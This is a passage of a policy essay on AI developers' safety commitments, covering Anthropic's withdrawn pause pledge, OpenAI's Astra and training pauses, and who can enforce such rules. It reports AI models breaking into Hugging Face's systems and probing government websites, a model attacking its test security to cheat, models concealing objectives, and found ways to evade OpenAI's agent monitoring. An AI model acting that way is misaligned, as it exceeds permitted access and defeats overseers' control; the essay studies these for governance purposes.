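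Supporters of the change also give different reasons for it. Anthropic cited the political climate as one of its main reasons. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new, and that he supported the revision mostly because it fixed design flaws. He acknowledges the difference and believes both accounts are honest. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still defending the change in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility.

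This suggests that Anthropic learned less than the length of its explanation implies, though it doesn't show that the decision was distorted. Anthropic learned that its tests were poor and that governments would not soon step in. It had known from the start that rivals might not stop and that stopping would be costly, and the promise was supposed to withstand those pressures.

### Timing, approval and notice

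Anthropic did withdraw the commitment before having to act on it. The company had not found that any model crossed the higher thresholds, though it admitted that month that ruling this out was getting harder. Thomas recalled staff discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025. The early timing makes the withdrawal more defensible than the security change of May 2025, which came when the safeguards were about to take effect. But Anthropic's leaders already thought they might cross the thresholds within two years, so they knew roughly when the pressure would be strongest, even though it had not yet reached that point.

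Karnofsky preferred changing the commitment early to waiting, because a company that dropped its rule at the last moment would teach others that companies abandon safety commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. GovAI at first reacted badly to the change but came to a similar view after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its exception when the time came, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down its contribution to the danger. Or it could admit that it would not pause, and publish more about its risks. GovAI thought the last option was the most honest, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause.

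That comparison treats the pause as all or nothing. A fourth option was to promise a shorter delay that Anthropic could sustain. GovAI also recognises what the company gave up, since deploying a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, while a report admitting that the risks are too high will attract much less attention. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger builds up gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would hardly ever hold back when doing so would seriously hurt it, and promised to admit it publicly if he was wrong. In October, Amodei counted the delay of a model called Mythos among the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, and Mowshowitz agreed that those sacrifices were substantial.

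Anthropic's leaders approved the withdrawal of a commitment that bound them. AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports that Amodei and the board backed the withdrawal unanimously. Mowshowitz learned that, when the company announced it, the board had approved it only "very recently". In the same week, the US defence secretary was threatening to cancel Anthropic's Pentagon contract unless it allowed unrestricted military use of its technology. There is no sign that the threat caused the withdrawal, since many employees had been able to see similar drafts for at least three months. Nobody without a stake in the company's success had to agree to the withdrawal. In Ontario, by contrast, a patient who wants to cancel a Ulysses agreement must first satisfy an independent assessor.

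Anthropic openly announced the main change, which was that it was giving up its unilateral commitments. It explained why at length and let a senior employee argue with critics in public, but it was less open about the other changes. For five of its earlier and later revisions, the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, but not for this one, the largest. Zhu found 86 material changes. The company's account failed to identify 58 of them clearly and did not mention 27 even in general terms. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

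Zhu would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. That would help people see what they had lost, but only after the change was made. Anthropic's staff could read drafts of its new policy for months, and a few outsiders saw previews. Everyone else learned of the policy on 24 February, the day it took effect.

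## What did developers do when their models reached a danger threshold?

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before it had to pause for any model. But between May 2025 and November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle models they thought might be too dangerous to treat as usual. The main questions about each decision are whether a rule already covered it, who declared that the model had reached the threshold, what stopped and for how long, and who decided to continue.

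### New safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the ability to give such help in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had this ability. Its policy still required the safeguards, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

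Anthropic added protection because it was in doubt about the model, without waiting for worried staff to prove the danger as NASA did before the Challenger launch. The doubt lasted more than nine months, and a rule that required proof would have triggered no added protection in that time.

Anthropic added filters that checked conversations for help with weapons. It also made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to pause and put the model on sale the same day. Anthropic had itself decided what the safeguards needed to achieve, and had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier. The rule did lead Anthropic to spend money and effort before it was sure of the danger. But this case didn't test whether the rule would have made Anthropic hold back a finished model.

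The next month, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI similarly announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites this as a precedent for how the company handled Astra a year later.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. At first, the company gave access only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important systems. It put Mythos-class models on general release in June.

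None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so none required this delay. The company's leaders chose the more cautious option at their own discretion.

However, the restriction applied to customers and did not stop Anthropic from developing its next models. Holding back a release is easier than halting training because the company still has the model and can keep improving it, perhaps building the sort of hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

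### How OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's case is the fullest, and it began with two separate events. In July 2026, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
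| July | Stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| July to August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | Threshold finding |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold | Both |
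| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |

The best-known part of the story is OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's own statements make the pause easy to misread. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the finding about Astra as OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

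The pause began before the threshold finding about Astra. On 30 July, a week before that finding, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the break-in forced the company to pause training. On 1 September, OpenAI also wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

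The hold on the largest run is harder to classify. OpenAI intended the run for future versions of Astra, and kept it on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The hold lasted at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and about a month if it began with the two-week pause. OpenAI ended the hold when it decided that its new requirements were in place. That is a better reason to resume than reaching a preset date, but OpenAI had written those requirements during the pause and decided for itself that it had met them.

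### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described OpenAI's steps of 7 August as following the framework. But OpenAI stopped only the activities on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. It let the others continue and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems.

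OpenAI could defend this by saying that the controls it announced specified the necessary safeguards, so the duty to halt had already ended for any work that met them. Or it could say that the duty had not begun, because failing to rule out a Critical capability is different from finding one.

Under the second defence, the rule would rarely apply. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in the same announcement that declared its safeguards good enough for release, so it never officially had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards. The largest training run had resumed four days before that announcement.

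OpenAI took weeks to designate Astra because it was testing the model. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI thought the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also found that it could break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

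Still, OpenAI acted before it had these results. Like Anthropic in 2025, it tightened its controls because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. The finding of 7 August led to real restrictions within a day, and OpenAI probably would not have announced them in those terms if it had never written the framework.

### How OpenAI decided to go on

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. So three weeks before the company judged the safeguards sufficient, it had already said that it expected to reach that conclusion.

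The evidence OpenAI published was mostly favourable. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol, tested without the safeguards that protect the public version, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

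These results show a large improvement, but they don't establish whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Astra still complied with about one in 12 of the trick requests. OpenAI relied on other protections to catch these, including automated filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. A model could also have passed the cheating test by recognising it as a test. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so outsiders couldn't check the conclusion against one.

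OpenAI ran these tests, chose the standard and made the decision. It promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra but did not give them a veto. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model. By 11 September, Astra was out and in such heavy use that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The people who judged the safeguards worked for a company that stood to gain a great deal from a favourable answer, though this doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

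### What the rule missed

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so the duty to halt had never applied to the model that broke into Hugging Face. Astra, which did trigger that duty, had harmed nobody.

OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it was not using them everywhere in its own research. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and testing in which models used tools. The framework's detailed rules for High models mostly concern release, and the harm came before release. OpenAI has since said it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework.

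One of OpenAI's new measures is an if-then rule. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous or weigh the downsides of stopping against what a rival might do. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

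A rule like this can work because the pause is short and the people on duty can usually find out what happened. It would be much harder to apply to a whole model, because the doubt might last for months.

In September, another incident led OpenAI to pause training of its latest models. Its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the pause the second of its kind in three months. On 23 October, the company said it had tightened security, barred internet access and resumed training, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The new incident came within weeks of OpenAI restarting its largest run under requirements meant to make training safe, though it does not prove that the company was wrong to release Astra.

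### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It had recently found evidence that its models, too, had broken into real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Three months later, Anthropic also announced a delay.

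Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, Amodei wrote in an essay passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The postponement will presumably delay the model's release too, but Amodei announced no delay to any model that was ready for release. News reports on 30 November differed on what Anthropic was delaying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause in the release but also wrote that the company had pushed back training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentioned only training.

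He didn't cite a threshold as the reason, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) than it had at the time. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others.

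Anthropic's policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither appears to have applied. Amodei said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably did not have a clear lead. Anthropic also did not say that its competitors had all made a strong case for their models' safety. It therefore appears to have chosen to slow down when its policy did not require it to.

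Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is the kind of promise Pettit warns about, because it depends entirely on what the company continues to believe.

### How much difference does six weeks make?

The six-week delay probably does little to change when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated with its model of AI progress that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

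The delay has so little effect partly because Anthropic is continuing its other research. Staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining begins. The group expects Anthropic's planned two-week wait before using new models in research to slow progress more than this delay, if the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

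The estimate comes from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer pause than Anthropic does. It also measures how much the delay slows progress, which Amodei did not give as the main purpose. The delay could be worthwhile even if it barely slows progress, provided Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal before it has a more dangerous model to protect. Nobody can judge whether it was worthwhile until Anthropic reports what it achieved.

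One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. The commenters had no way to check. To do so, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic had planned to use its computers in November and December.

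The announcement did not obviously hurt the company either. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Nolan reports that they rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the news. One morning's trading proves little, since share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not treat a short delay as a disaster. This weakens the claim that a company in this position cannot afford one.

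### Rules against discretion

| Case | Did a published rule call for action? | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | It could not rule out a weapons capability | Nothing | No delay |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | No | Mythos's skill with software flaws | General release | Until June |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | No | Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
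| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | It could not rule out a Critical cyber capability | Some work on Astra, and its release | About a month for the release |
| OpenAI, September to October 2026 | No | Agents probing government websites | Training of its latest models | Until October |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No | A decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

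In each case, the company itself declared the trigger, and decided or will decide when to go on.

Someone who trusts developers' judgment could cite the table as support. Four of the six decisions, including every broad halt in training, went beyond what any published rule required. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic should be free to judge when a pause made sense. Nine months after the company withdrew its pause commitment, it voluntarily held back its next model, so a binding rule might have added nothing.

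But both of OpenAI's discretionary pauses came after something had already gone wrong. This fits Dillon and Tinsley's argument that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses. The two decisions made under written rules were based on test results and came before the model involved had caused any known harm. This is an important advantage of written rules, because the first clear sign of a biological danger could be an outbreak.

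Anthropic's two discretionary delays fit this pattern less well. The company held back Mythos because of what the model could do, and Amodei says no incident caused the November delay. By then, however, Anthropic was under heavy public pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei may have decided on the merits, but leaders who slow down under public criticism might not do so when attention moves elsewhere.

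The rules got the companies to act but were much less effective at controlling when they could proceed. Both sets of rules took effect while the companies were still unsure about the danger, which answers the common worry that developers will wait for proof that never comes. But each company decided which safeguards were enough, and neither kept a finished model off the market for long.

Six decisions by two companies are too few to settle the argument. Only two of the decisions fell under a written rule, and both times the company followed the rule at least in part. If developers followed their rules only half the time, and each decision was independent, there would still be a one-in-four chance of them following both. OpenAI's threshold finding came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody can know how firmly OpenAI would have treated Astra without it.

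The table also leaves out decisions that led to no action, so comparing the developers that stopped can't show how many others should have. A developer that concludes from ambiguous tests that its model is below a threshold has no pause to announce. If competitive pressure distorts judgment, it may do so most often in these decisions, which outsiders are least likely to notice.

The known pauses lasted weeks, and the companies expected to finish the necessary work in that time. A pause commitment is meant for a harder case than any of these, one in which a model has crossed a threshold, adequate safeguards are a year or more away and a rival is close behind.

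## Who can hold an AI developer to its commitments?

In that harder case, the company's leaders may decide to go on despite their promise. Anyone who wants to hold them to it must know what is happening inside the company, have the power to stop it, and keep that power when the leaders object. A Dutch judge ruling on P's directive meets all three conditions. The people who might hold an AI developer to its commitments range from its own staff to foreign regulators.

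### OpenAI's advisers and board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is well informed, since it approves the company's accounts of how each capability could cause severe harm. But OpenAI's leadership employs the group's members and can reject its recommendations.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. If OpenAI tried to remove this power, the two attorneys general could cite a written agreement against it.

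A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't guarantee that the dismissal will last or that the directors will keep their seats. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted and investors applied pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. People still dispute what lay behind the dismissal, and OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the episode doesn't show how a board would fare if it tried to enforce one.

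### Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a legal structure that could commit the company to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees whose special share lets them elect and remove directors.

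Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees have had the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. They also appoint their own successors. They have to notify a committee of the board first, but the executives don't pick their own overseers.

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards, but they may still struggle to judge a disputed test. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

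Accounts of the Trust's powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

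Both are partly right. The Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, but otherwise it learns of decisions only after the executives have made them. The trustees could then replace directors, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the executives. That might take weeks, but the company can release a model in a day.

The Trust might also block a weaker safety policy, because the board has to approve changes and the Trust chooses most of the board. But the directors it chooses vote as they see fit. The board already included some of them when it backed the withdrawal of the pause commitment in February 2026, reportedly without dissent.

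The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In early October, one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie under the rules in place before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

It has never been clear whether anyone can overrule the Trust. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. loops found nothing in the 2026 company charter that would let them do so, but the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

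Anthropic's seven founders now hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the company's November share offering. Employees hold another class of share that votes only on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. So the chief executive, who is one of the founders, could not overrule it alone but could with the support of enough colleagues.

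The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust would then have more control over their successors than it has over the people who made and withdrew the pause commitment.

### What the prospectus tells investors

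Public shareholders can't use their votes to make Anthropic keep or break its promises. The company warns that they will generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, hold shares with no vote on general matters.

Investors without votes can still create pressure. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would still have it after the company missed a revenue target.

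Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A commitment that takes effect when tests reveal a danger offers less protection if those tests are getting worse.

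The prospectus promises much less about restraint. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but that slowing down had to be an industry-wide effort. Within five weeks it had unilaterally postponed training its next model, so it was willing to do somewhat more than it had told investors, though nothing in the prospectus obliged it to.

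Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The company has therefore told investors that its business depends on reaching its automated-research threshold, for which it recommends the strictest safeguards.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, so people whom a model might harm can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold a minimum stake, which is never more than $2 million of shares. They would probably lose, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision no sensible person would approve.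 ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room" on its promise.

### Employees

Employees are often the first to know that a company is departing from its policy. Anthropic must show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its employees. Until July 2026 it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but it changed the rule because it decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

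Staff who think Anthropic is breaking its policy can report it anonymously and choose whom to tell. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the choices must be a board member. The company must investigate, update the board every quarter and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It also must not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

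California law gives similar protection to employees at large developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state's attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But neither the policy nor the law lets an employee stop a training run.

An employee who has warned the company without success can resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was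 strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Resignations like these can add to the public pressure on a company. But a person who resigns can no longer see what the company does next, and their replacement may be more comfortable with it.

Employees have much more power as a group than individually. A company that lost most of its researchers could not train its next model, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's removal of the chief executive in four days. That example doesn't show that employees would enforce a safety commitment, and those who own shares would have a financial reason not to enforce a long pause.

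### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a developer and can examine models and systems that the public cannot. METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October 2026 after one such arrangement. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had deep access and spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company.

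Testers found several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's framework. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra.

The findings described the system as it stood on 21 July, and METR published them on 22 October, seven weeks after OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI could have acted on them sooner, but outsiders could not have used them to question that judgment when it was made. The researchers could not require OpenAI to fix anything, and a company can choose not to invite evaluators back.

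Anthropic's outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But they receive a risk report only after executives have approved it, and up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

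Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether the results were safe.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Since 2025, governments have begun to give safety frameworks legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

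New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

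| Law | In force | Enforced by | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

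The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. At that rate, the European maximum would be about $2 billion.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if the risk is serious enough, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can therefore stop a release, but this power doesn't extend to a company that keeps training a model in the United States without offering it in Europe.

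In February 2026, weeks after California's law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of such a model, in case the model itself acts against the company's intentions. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

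OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could. The list of required safeguards in OpenAI's framework doesn't contain that condition, but the description of the risk beside it refers to long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied.

The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the fine. Even if the attorney general sought it, OpenAI could argue that it had followed a reasonable reading of a rule it wrote. Under Ontario's law, by contrast, a person who has lost capacity cannot decide what their Ulysses agreement requires.

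### Changing the rule first

A larger gap in these laws is that a developer can weaken its framework before it has to comply with it. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and security, but it doesn't say how strict the framework must be. Suppose a company has promised to stop training any model that crosses a threshold. It could change this on Monday to a promise to publish a report, keep training on Tuesday, and publish the new text and its justification within 30 days. The attorney general might argue that the old version applied until the new one was published, but the company could avoid that argument by publishing the new version on Monday.

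The duty to justify a change still has some use because it prevents a company from keeping a strict rule on its website while following a looser one in private, and it gives critics a stated reason to respond to. But as Zhu argues, a justification can explain why a framework changed without identifying what changed, and neither California nor the EU requires developers to identify each change.

It can even be hard to tell what a company had promised on a given day. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Anthropic publishes an itemised list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document it wrote to meet its legal duties. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the list against them.

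A developer could also avoid being legally bound by its most ambitious promises by putting them in a different document from the promises it must legally keep. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it uses separate documents where laws demand something more or different. OpenAI also has a separate framework for its legal duties. The document containing the ambitious promises would bind the developer only if a court treated it as part of the developer's framework under the law.

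A law could avoid the problem by setting its own standard. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition. The EU partly sets its own standard. Developers who sign the code promise to proceed only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. If they loosen those criteria, the AI Act still requires them to reduce the risks, and the Commission can judge for itself whether they have done enough.

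### Consumer protection and investors' suits

A company that breaks a safety commitment may also have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against companies that mislead customers about something that matters to them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A subpoena does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

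The FTC's record on privacy shows how it could turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about how private their information was, and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A company needs the agency's agreement to change an FTC order, unlike its own privacy policy, which it can rewrite whenever it likes.

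The FTC has also acted against a company that changed its promise before going against it. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers it would not share their personal information, then revised its policy and rented out information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to the earlier customers was unfair. It could argue this because those customers had handed over their information under the old terms. Few people have given an AI developer anything so specific in return for a promise to pause. A business that pays for help with coding probably didn't choose the product because of such a promise, which would make it harder to show that the promise mattered to customers.

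Investors can sue over misleading statements, but only for money they lost. Those who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its shares rose, its investors would have nothing to recover, however much danger it had created for everyone else.

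The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus also make such a suit harder to win. An investor who has read about catastrophic risks can hardly claim to have been deceived about them. A company that expects to change its policy has good reason to tell investors beforehand, because they then have weaker grounds for complaint when it does.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed such a case to proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million. The threat of a suit may make a board more careful, but the court heard this case only after the crashes.

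### Where Ulysses' crew stood

Ulysses' crew knew what he had ordered and why. They held the ropes, he could not replace them while he was tied up, and he had told them in advance to ignore any order to release him. The table compares the possible enforcers on whether they know what the developer committed to and why, whether they control the means of enforcing it, and whether the developer can replace them.

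| Enforcer | What they can see | What they can compel | Can the company remove or overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Test results and safeguards | Nothing | Yes |
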